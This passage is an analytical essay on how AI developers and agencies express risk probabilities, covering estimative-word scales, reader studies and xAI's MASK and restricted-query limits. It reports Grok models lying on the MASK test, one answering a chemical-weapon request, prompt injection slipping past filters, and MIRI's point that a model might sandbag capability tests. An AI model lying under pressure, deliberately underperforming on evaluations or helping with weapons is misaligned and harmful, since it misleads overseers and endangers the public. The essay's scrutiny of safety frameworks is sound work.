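Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. One said the table gave language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Kent agreed and gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed usage and found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

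*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA.

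### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies now use a scale set by Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. The version below comes from its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

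| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| No separate band | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
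| No separate band | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The bands of Directive 203 meet at their edges, while those of the climate panel overlap, so on the panel's scale an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Both systems separate likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Climate panel authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high. When they understand a process poorly, they summarize the evidence and how far experts agree, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

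The choice of scale makes a large difference when applied to AI. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report called undetected severe misalignment "very unlikely". That would mean a 5–20% chance under Directive 203 and 0–10% under the climate panel's scale. If the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, as in the earlier invented calculation, the chance of both misalignment and failed safeguards is 2–8% on the first scale and 0–4% on the second. Anthropic may well have meant a much smaller probability.

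Both scales are also too coarse at the low end. In the original invented example, the chance of at least one extra attack in a year is about 4%, which an intelligence analyst would call "almost no chance", yet the model adds 40 expected deaths a year. The climate panel's lowest band covers everything below 1%, so one chance in 200 and one in a billion get the same label. For an attack that kills 1,000 people, the first means five expected deaths and the second means a millionth of one.

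### What readers think the words mean

Psychologists have since tested the poets' claim that readers miss the intended meaning. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

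The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences, and the second could also open the panel's table at any time. The third saw the panel's numerical range beside each word, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

| Result | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Median reading of "very likely" (above 90%) | 86% | 90% |
| Median reading of "very unlikely" (below 10%) | 33% | 17% |
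| Best estimates outside the panel's range | 53% | 41% |

The first column combines the group that saw no guidelines with the group that could open the table of definitions. The definitions helped a little, but many people still interpreted the words their own way. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

Even with the range printed beside the words, the typical reading of "very unlikely" was still above 10%. Double negatives in some of the sentences may have contributed, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. But a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, also found that people pulled probabilities toward the middle. In all 25 of its samples, from 24 countries and 17 languages, people read the panel's statements as closer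 to 50% than the panel intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the number of valid responses at almost 11,000. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, Fordham University reported, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

This gives AI companies a self-interested reason to publish numbers. If the public reads "very unlikely" as a one-in-three chance, people will think a catastrophe is far more probable than the company meant. They will also underestimate safeguards that the company calls "very likely" to work.

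Where the numbers appear matters too. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats and measured how far the range of probabilities the person took a phrase to mean overlapped with the range in Directive 203. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% when the directive says 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined 19, an overlap of 53%.

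| Format | Average overlap with the directive | Best estimates inside the directive's range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers that appear when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of people given a link to the table clicked it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements. If a company defined "unlikely" in an appendix, probably few of its readers would look up the definition. Readers were also less consistent about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety reports because they mostly describe bad outcomes as unlikely.

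Even the order of a probability word and its number can affect how people interpret them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which, when the word came first, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", people tended to give outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one.

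Medicine has similar problems. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, pooled earlier studies and found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, with wide variation between individuals.

These experiments used statements about climate, foreign policy and health, not the wording of AI frameworks. The results for "unlikely" probably still apply, because Anthropic and the EU Code use the same word. Readers may disagree even more about "plausible", "foreseeable" and "non-trivial", which don't appear on either official scale.

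### What rounding costs

One could still defend words by arguing that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for numbers to add anything. Friedman and colleagues tested that argument on world politics, a field that many people consider too complex for precise probabilities. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, part of a government-sponsored forecasting tournament. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

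The volunteers gave their forecasts as percentages. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and checked how much accuracy the rounding lost. With three equal categories, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if it does not.

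| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, "superforecasters" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, medium and high | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost far more than the others. Their percentage losses are so high partly because their errors were very small to begin with.

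The study supports Directive 203 more strongly than it supports precise percentages. Using seven well-chosen bands reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by almost nothing, while using a low, medium and high scale lost useful information. A safety report that uses only "very low", "low" and "moderate" may lose useful information too.

The evidence is weaker for catastrophes. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and each question had a clear answer, so they could learn from their mistakes. Developers have no similar record of AI disasters to learn from. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven equal categories slightly improved the median result for forecasters as a whole, although it made the superforecasters' results much worse. An ordinary expert's estimate of 2% may therefore be no better than "somewhere under 14%", and catastrophe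 estimates usually fall in that range.

### Should companies use words or numbers?

The main argument for using words instead of numbers is that a number can imply knowledge nobody has. A figure like 0.3% looks calculated even if it was a guess. This worry has some basis. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, notes that people's intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident. The climate panel chose words partly because its authors disagreed, and a vague word could cover several opinions.

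Budescu, Broomell and Por replied that readers' interpretations of the words probably vary more than the experts' opinions do. A word chosen to hide a small disagreement among experts can therefore create a larger one among readers. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, which the panel can hardly have meant.

A published scale also doesn't require false precision, because its ranges can be as wide as the uncertainty. In the 2009 experiment, people gave narrower estimates when they saw narrower ranges. A scale for AI could have bands that fall by a factor of ten: 1–10% a year, 0.1–1%, 0.01–0.1%, and so on. For an attack that kills 1,000 people, those bands correspond to 10–100, 1–10 and 0.1–1 expected deaths a year. A company that could not choose one band could say "somewhere between 0.01% and 5%", which would be more useful than "non-trivial" because "non-trivial"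 could mean either figure.

People can also come to accept numerical probabilities. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts put figures from 0/10 to 10/10 beside the words they used for likelihood between 2004 and 2011. The analysts resisted at first, partly because the figures looked like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments.

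However, a scale does not guarantee consistent use. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the climate panel had not updated its uncertainty language since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. In 2026, researchers were still proposing ways to put the guidance into practice, including Miersch, Lamb and colleagues in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

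The law has a better reason to use words instead of percentages. Judges have applied "foreseeable" to accidents for generations without attaching a percentage to it, and later courts can compare new cases with those decisions. The word also lets a court consider what the developer knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm. A fixed limit of 1% would leave little room for this, and each side would hire an expert to dispute whether the risk exceeded the limit.

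But legal terms gain meaning only through court cases. The events that SB 53 covers should be rare, so courts may need many years to settle what counts as a "material" risk of catastrophe. A developer has to decide whether a risk is material before each release. Even a court that prefers verbal standards to numerical ones could use a company's numbers as evidence of what the company had foreseen.

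Using words instead of numbers does the least harm when deciding which risks a policy should cover, because a danger can deserve study before anyone can estimate its odds. Kent allowed the word "possible" for such cases. Words are hardest to defend when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. When a safety committee agrees that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, each member has presumably compared the risk with some idea of how much is too much. Those ideas may differ widely, as they did among Kent's colleagues, who agreed on their wording but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

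## Did xAI's benchmark cutoffs measure risk?

Most developers decide whether to accept a risk by a verbal standard such as "sufficiently minimize". From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI's published policy instead set two maximum test scores for release, called "risk acceptance criteria". One was for the share of dangerous questions that a model answers instead of refusing, and the other was for how often it lies under pressure. Neither score is a probability of harm, and xAI never published the information an outsider would need to convert them into one.

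### The draft of February 2025

In February 2025, xAI released a draft policy for its future models that listed six public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on biology and hacking. The company had not yet chosen the cutoffs, so it wrote "X%" for each one and gave an example cutoff next to a score for comparison. The last column of the table shows how Grok 4, released that July, scored on the same benchmarks without safeguards.

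| Benchmark | Subject | Example cutoff | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | 35.4%, best AI models (22.1%, expert virologists) | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | 79%, human experts | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in protocols | 20% | 38.4%, average expert | 47% |
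| Cybench | Hacking competition problems | 30% | 35%, best AI model | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

The Grok 4 scores come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a summary of safety tests, except for the ProtocolQA score, which comes from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The four comparison scores that came from AI models were already above the example cutoffs.

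xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate "only if" a model's scores are within the cutoffs, but not whether the safeguards would be on during the tests. With them off, a model as good as GPT-4 would fail no matter how strong its safeguards were. With them on, a model could pass just by refusing to answer, the flaw that led OpenAI to drop a similar method in April 2025.

The draft also gave example cutoffs for loss of control. Four concerned a model's preferences, such as whether it favored outcomes that gave it more power. Another was a 50% limit on lying in a test called MASK, the only example in the draft that xAI later adopted.

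### The two limits of August 2025

xAI had promised a revised version within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. On August 20, xAI published the finished framework. It had removed the six capability cutoffs and set two limits on deployment.

- A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries".
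- Its dishonesty rate on MASK must be less than 1 in 2.

A restricted query is a biology or chemistry question that could help someone make a weapon. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to build a private set of restricted and harmless queries. Separately, it worked with outside experts to identify the steps where a weapon-maker is most likely to get stuck, and it uses automated filters to block detailed help with those steps.

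MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and told the tourist the opposite, it lied.

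A model that dodges the question, refuses, or has no consistent belief does not count as lying, so a model can score below 50% without being honest most of the time. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%.

xAI set no numerical limits for other dangers. For cyberattacks, it relied on training its models to refuse and on outside tests that found them weaker than human professionals. It considered the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable because its models had probably not learned any secret information and governments control the materials. It also left itself an exception, under which the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified.

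### What a 1 in 20 answer rate allows

If a model is right at the limit and answers 5% of restricted queries, a person who makes 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). After 100 tries, the chance is more than 99%.

Real tries are probably not independent. A filter may block the same question every time. In the extreme case, the model always answers 5% of the questions and never answers the rest, so someone who asks a single question 20 times has a 5% chance of success, instead of the 64% chance that independent tries would give. But people learn from refusals, and someone who finds a wording that gets past the filter can share it and reuse it for other questions, so their later tries will succeed much more than 5% of the time.

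The difference matters most when someone needs several answers. Suppose a plan requires five, and the model answers 5% of first attempts.

| Assumption | Chance of getting all five answers |
|---|---|
| One independent try at each | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 20 independent tries at each | 11% |
| 20 independent tries at finding one wording that works for all five | 64% |

All three rows are consistent with the same score on xAI's test. The score also doesn't account for how many people will try, how much an answer helps someone who could also use a textbook, or how many would die. In the invented example from the start, 200 people a year attempt an attack, and a new model without safeguards would add 400 expected deaths a year. Suppose a single answer gives an attacker all the model's help. If each attacker asks once, a model at the limit adds 20 expected deaths a year (400 × 5%). If each makes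 20 independent tries, it adds about 257 (400 × 64%). With ten times as many attackers, both figures would be ten times higher.

An answer rate is therefore one useful input to a risk estimate, because it gives some indication of how well the safeguards work. The MASK score is harder to use even as an input. xAI included it because deception may increase the risk of losing control of a model, but the company also wrote that exact loss-of-control scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Without a scenario, nobody can estimate how much more likely a disaster becomes when a model lies 49% of the time instead of 20%.

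### How the Grok models scored

xAI published MASK scores for each of the models below. The limits were in force for the first five.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty on MASK (limit: 50%) | Restricted biology and chemistry queries (limit: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | No figure |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No figure |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | No figure |
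| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | The filter missed 3% in biology and 0% in chemistry |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | No figure |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, on a test that excludes obvious role-play | Answered 2.1% in biology and 3.3% in chemistry, on new tests |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, on the same test as Grok 4.5 | Answered none, on the same tests as Grok 4.5 |

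Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, exceeded the MASK limit six days after xAI published that limit. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says that the model's MASK rate was higher than Grok 4's but does not mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. The company also argued that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

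That explanation is weak. The framework had no exemption for programming models, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that people could use this model as a general chatbot. A programming agent also edits files and runs commands, so if lying matters for loss of control, it should matter there too. xAI could have invoked its exception for benefits that outweigh a benchmark's risks, but it did not.

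Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit too, in the mode where it answers without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes an experiment with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Adding a few sentences that told the model to be truthful cut its dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without, which was still over the limit. xAI had written in its framework that it used system prompts to tell its models not to deceive, but the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained no explicit instruction of this kind.

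The experiment also shows that a MASK score depends on the instructions a model is given as well as on the model itself. A developer can halve the score by changing the instructions, without retraining the model.

Grok 4.1 passed with 49%. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, that score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate of lying could easily be above the 50% limit. xAI had not included a safety margin.

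xAI's evidence on restricted queries was thinner. Before November 2025 it reported only how often its models answered harmful requests in general, and the rates were close to zero. It then discovered that it had been running only the English questions from a test in six languages. On the full test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of these requests with reasoning and 5% without. The 5% limit did not apply to this test, but the mistake shows how easily a near-perfect score can come from a faulty test.

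When xAI added prompt injection, a common way of tricking AI systems, the Grok 4.1 filter missed 20% of the restricted biology queries and 12% of the chemistry ones. The framework did not specify whether the limit covered queries like these. The model may have answered a smaller share, since it could have refused some of the queries the filter missed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no rate and says only that the filter stops "almost all direct requests".

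### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman rejected both limits in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. His main objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The test measures whether pressure from its instructions will make a model say something false, as in the zoo example. As in his criticism of OpenAI's revised framework, he was more worried about a model that hides its aims. Such a model could score 0% on MASK, and an honest model could still have harmful aims.

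He also thought that 50% would be far too high even if the test were relevant, and that a low score would mean less once xAI started training its models to achieve one. He argued that no existing benchmark can give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment. He preferred methods that limit the damage a misaligned model can do, or thorough audits of a model's behavior.

xAI had partly anticipated this. It wrote in the framework that a model might behave differently if it recognized a test, and that realistic tests are hard to build. But it did not explain why a MASK score should decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

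Stein-Perlman called the limit on restricted queries "on the right track" but thought it was ineffective. A fixed list of questions does not show what happens when real people keep trying, and the average is meaningless if one jailbreak works on every question. He wanted xAI to have testers attack its safeguards and to have a plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. He reported that Grok 4 answered a direct request for help making a chemical weapon even after xAI published its near-zero answer rates, although it soon began to refuse.

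His objection to MASK is convincing. xAI later concluded that the test counted some harmless behavior as lying, and for Grok 4.5 it switched to MASK-Rectified, which does not count obvious role-play. The drop from 27% to 0.67% may therefore be due more to the new scoring than to a more honest model.

### The case for limits that a model can fail

The best argument for xAI's limits is that Stein-Perlman could show that the company had broken one just by comparing 71.9% with the 50% limit. Nobody can do that with OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's verbal standards. MASK is also public, so outsiders with access to a model can run the test.

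This argument is weaker for restricted queries, because only xAI had the questions and it rarely reported a result. Still, the limit was strict as written. Meta's example criterion from 2026 allows unsafe answers to 20% of ordinary questions on Meta's own test, four times the rate xAI allowed, although the two tests may not be equally hard.

A limit is useful only if exceeding it has consequences. xAI's 50% limit let outsiders see that the company had broken its own rule, but it did not stop xAI from releasing either of the two models that exceeded it. xAI judged each model to present a low risk overall and did not publicly acknowledge either breach.

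xAI could have kept a numeric limit but applied it to a better test. For example, it could have promised that skilled testers would need at least a certain number of hours to get a dangerous answer. That limit would still not be a probability of harm, but it would be closer to what an attacker faces.

### How the numbers disappeared

On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the policy its Frontier AI Framework and revised it to comply with California's new law. It kept both limits but replaced its own severity figures with the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The law took effect two days later. A MASK score above 50% drew only some criticism in 2025, but under the law it could have led to a fine for breaking the company's own framework.

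The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect six months later, on June 30, no longer sets a limit on answer rates or dishonesty, and it gives no figure for severity. It largely follows the EU Code of Practice, which xAI credits in footnotes. xAI now promises to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each major risk and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It considers the residual risk, using risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins". The framework OpenAI published a month earlier uses a similar phrase, "the scale and probability of harm".

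xAI did not explain in the new text why it had removed the limits. The California law gave it a reason to avoid numbers, but that does not prove a motive. The Code is a less likely explanation. xAI's numbers measured a safeguard and a tendency to lie, so neither could have served alone as one of the Code's capability tiers, but the company could have kept both alongside the tiers.

The new policy is better in one respect, because it covers the probability and severity of harm, which the old limits did not. It also drops the exception for benefits that outweigh a benchmark's risks. But xAI publishes neither its tiers nor its estimates, so outsiders can no longer tell whether it has broken a limit.

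xAI still runs the tests. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published two weeks after the change, called the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would both have met the two old limits on the new tests, although Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was almost three times as high as Grok 4.5's. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* already lists a successor, Grok 4.7.

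xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the "safety thresholds" in the June framework, but that framework contains no such figures. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average for expert virologists and more than four times the example cutoff in the 2025 draft. xAI has not published the score at which it would consider the model too dangerous.

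## Has any developer said what probability of harm it will accept?

No developer has published a maximum probability of catastrophe that it will accept. xAI's two limits, since dropped, capped how often a model misbehaved in a test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked for a maximum probability in twelve companies' frameworks and found none. Since then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks and OpenAI has added a second one, but none of these documents includes such a figure.

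In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos and colleagues describe two ways to write such a limit, or likelihood tolerance. They prefer to combine probability and severity per unit of time, as in "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". If severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe a scenario in words and cap its probability, for example at 0.1% a year for losing control of a model.

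Once a company sets a tolerance, it can work out how good its safeguards need to be. In the invented example, safeguards must stop 97.5% of added attacks to meet the limit of 0.01 a year. If the company's next model raises the attackers' success rate to 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the number of added attacks without safeguards doubles to 0.8 a year, and safeguards must stop 98.75% of them.

### Where the numbers are

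The table shows what each framework puts a number on.

| Framework | Severity of harm | Capability, test score or other proxy | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Words | Number: twice the normal pace of AI progress | Words: "plausibly" |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Words | Words, with numbered security levels | Words: "to an acceptable level" |
| Meta, 2026 | Words | Number: safe answers to 80% of dangerous questions, or 40% under attack (illustrative) | Words: "within acceptable levels" |
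| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Number: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Number: a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Words: "sufficiently minimize" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Number: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Words | Words: "acceptable risk levels" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Number: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Number: answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, lies on fewer than 1 in 2 test questions | Words: "foreseeable and non-trivial" |
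| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | A promise to estimate it, with no limit |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Scores for how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives | Scores for how easy a harm is to detect and predict | Score from 1 to 4, with no probabilities attached |
| Cohere | Rating from low to very high | No capability thresholds | Rating from low to very high |
| Microsoft | Words | Words | No figure |
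| Amazon | Words | Words | No figure |

NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, are the only two developers in the table that rate the likelihood of individual harms. METR also singled out their frameworks for emphasizing risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere's list, for example, includes malware and discriminatory outcomes. Such harms happen often enough for people to have a rough sense of their frequency, which may be why the two companies can rate their likelihood.

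Google DeepMind came closest in form with its 2024 cap on incidents, which would have been a tolerance if the company had published the amount. It has since removed numbers from its framework. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI progress, and had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and replaced the two cyber thresholds with a single definition.

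xAI came closest in effect, because outsiders could catch it breaking its limits. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, recorded that the company planned to add more thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It removed the two it had instead.

The industry's own account of its thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), describes them as a way to keep risks "within acceptable levels" but does not say what probability of harm is acceptable. It lists four features of the risks that frameworks suit best: the model adds to existing danger, the harm could be severe, there is a credible pathway to the harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. A developer can check all four without estimating how likely the harm is.

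### What the audits measured

Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They turned the framework by Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, for 780 scores in all. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The researchers read only the companies' own frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices its framework left out.

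The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. The table shows some of the companies' results, including those for the part of the audit on setting a risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 18% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
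| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

Even the scores in the last column are generous, because they include marks for statements that don't limit the probability of harm. xAI's entire 13% came from its figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion, which specifies only severity. For that figure, xAI got half the marks for describing a tolerance in words. Those marks were a third of the total for defining a tolerance, so xAI scored 17% for its definition. The definition counted for 80% of the tolerance score, and xAI got nothing for the other 20%, which covers how a company chose its tolerance. Meta got most of its marks for a list of catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent", which doesn't limit how often they may happen.

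No developer scored above 10% on the criterion that requires severity and probability together. Meta received 10% for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", and OpenAI received 10% for its definition of severe harm.

The audit has some weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company that announced it would accept a 20% yearly chance of a thousand deaths would have outscored all twelve on this criterion. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, which the paper discloses. The finding that no company had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which was in the version they read. These weaknesses don't affect the main result, because anyone can check whether a framework includes a probability.

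Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Of the four companies that had published no framework, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

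According to the index, thresholds are "rarely quantitative", a weakness that has persisted since its earlier editions. The institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. But the reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades don't show how much any company was marked down for missing numbers. The institute also took its indicators for this area, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, which is part of why the two audits agree.

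### Too few disasters to count

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that other industries already use, such as board risk committees, while the methods for setting and checking a risk tolerance for AI may not exist yet.

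Counting past disasters won't work. If similar models had been in public use for a combined 100 years and the true rate of catastrophe were 3% a year for each model, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes (0.97¹⁰⁰). A record of 100 years without one is some evidence against rates above 3%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.001%.

Nuclear engineers have few meltdowns to count, so they estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail and combine the results into an estimate for the whole plant. SaferAI tried a similar approach in December 2025, when it published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each of which divides an attack into steps. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how a given score on hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation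 then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

A simpler exercise produced numbers that can be compared with a limit. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. It then asked for the same probability assuming an AI model could match a top team of virologists on VCT, the practical virology test in xAI's draft policy, and again assuming safeguards were in place. The last column below counts each epidemic as 100,000 deaths, the minimum.

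| Assumption | Median expert's yearly probability | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI model | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 400 |

By these figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points, or 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent all but 100 of them. A regulator that would accept up to 50 added deaths a year would ask for more safeguards, and one that would accept up to 200 would not.

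The answers are opinions, and the people who gave them had misjudged an easier question. Most did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. The 1.5% could be wrong by a factor of ten. A company could still use it to check itself against a limit of, say, one in a million, which it would exceed by a wide margin.

xAI and Meta have both published steps or scenarios that lead to a catastrophe, but neither company gives a probability for any of them. None of the other ten companies in the audit gave one either.

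### Adversaries who adapt

Unlike a faulty pump or valve, an attacker looks for whatever the developer missed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in fields with mature risk assessment, the worst case is far less than extinction and the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself". An AI model, by contrast, might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

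For human attackers, this is a reason to have a tolerance. Suppose a company sets a limit of 0.01 added attacks a year, and its safeguards stop 97.5% of attempts. Attackers then share a new jailbreak, and the safeguards stop only 90%. The estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.04, four times the limit, and the company has to act. The jailbreak would not change whether the model meets a capability threshold.

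This works only if the company keeps track of attackers, and few promise to. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

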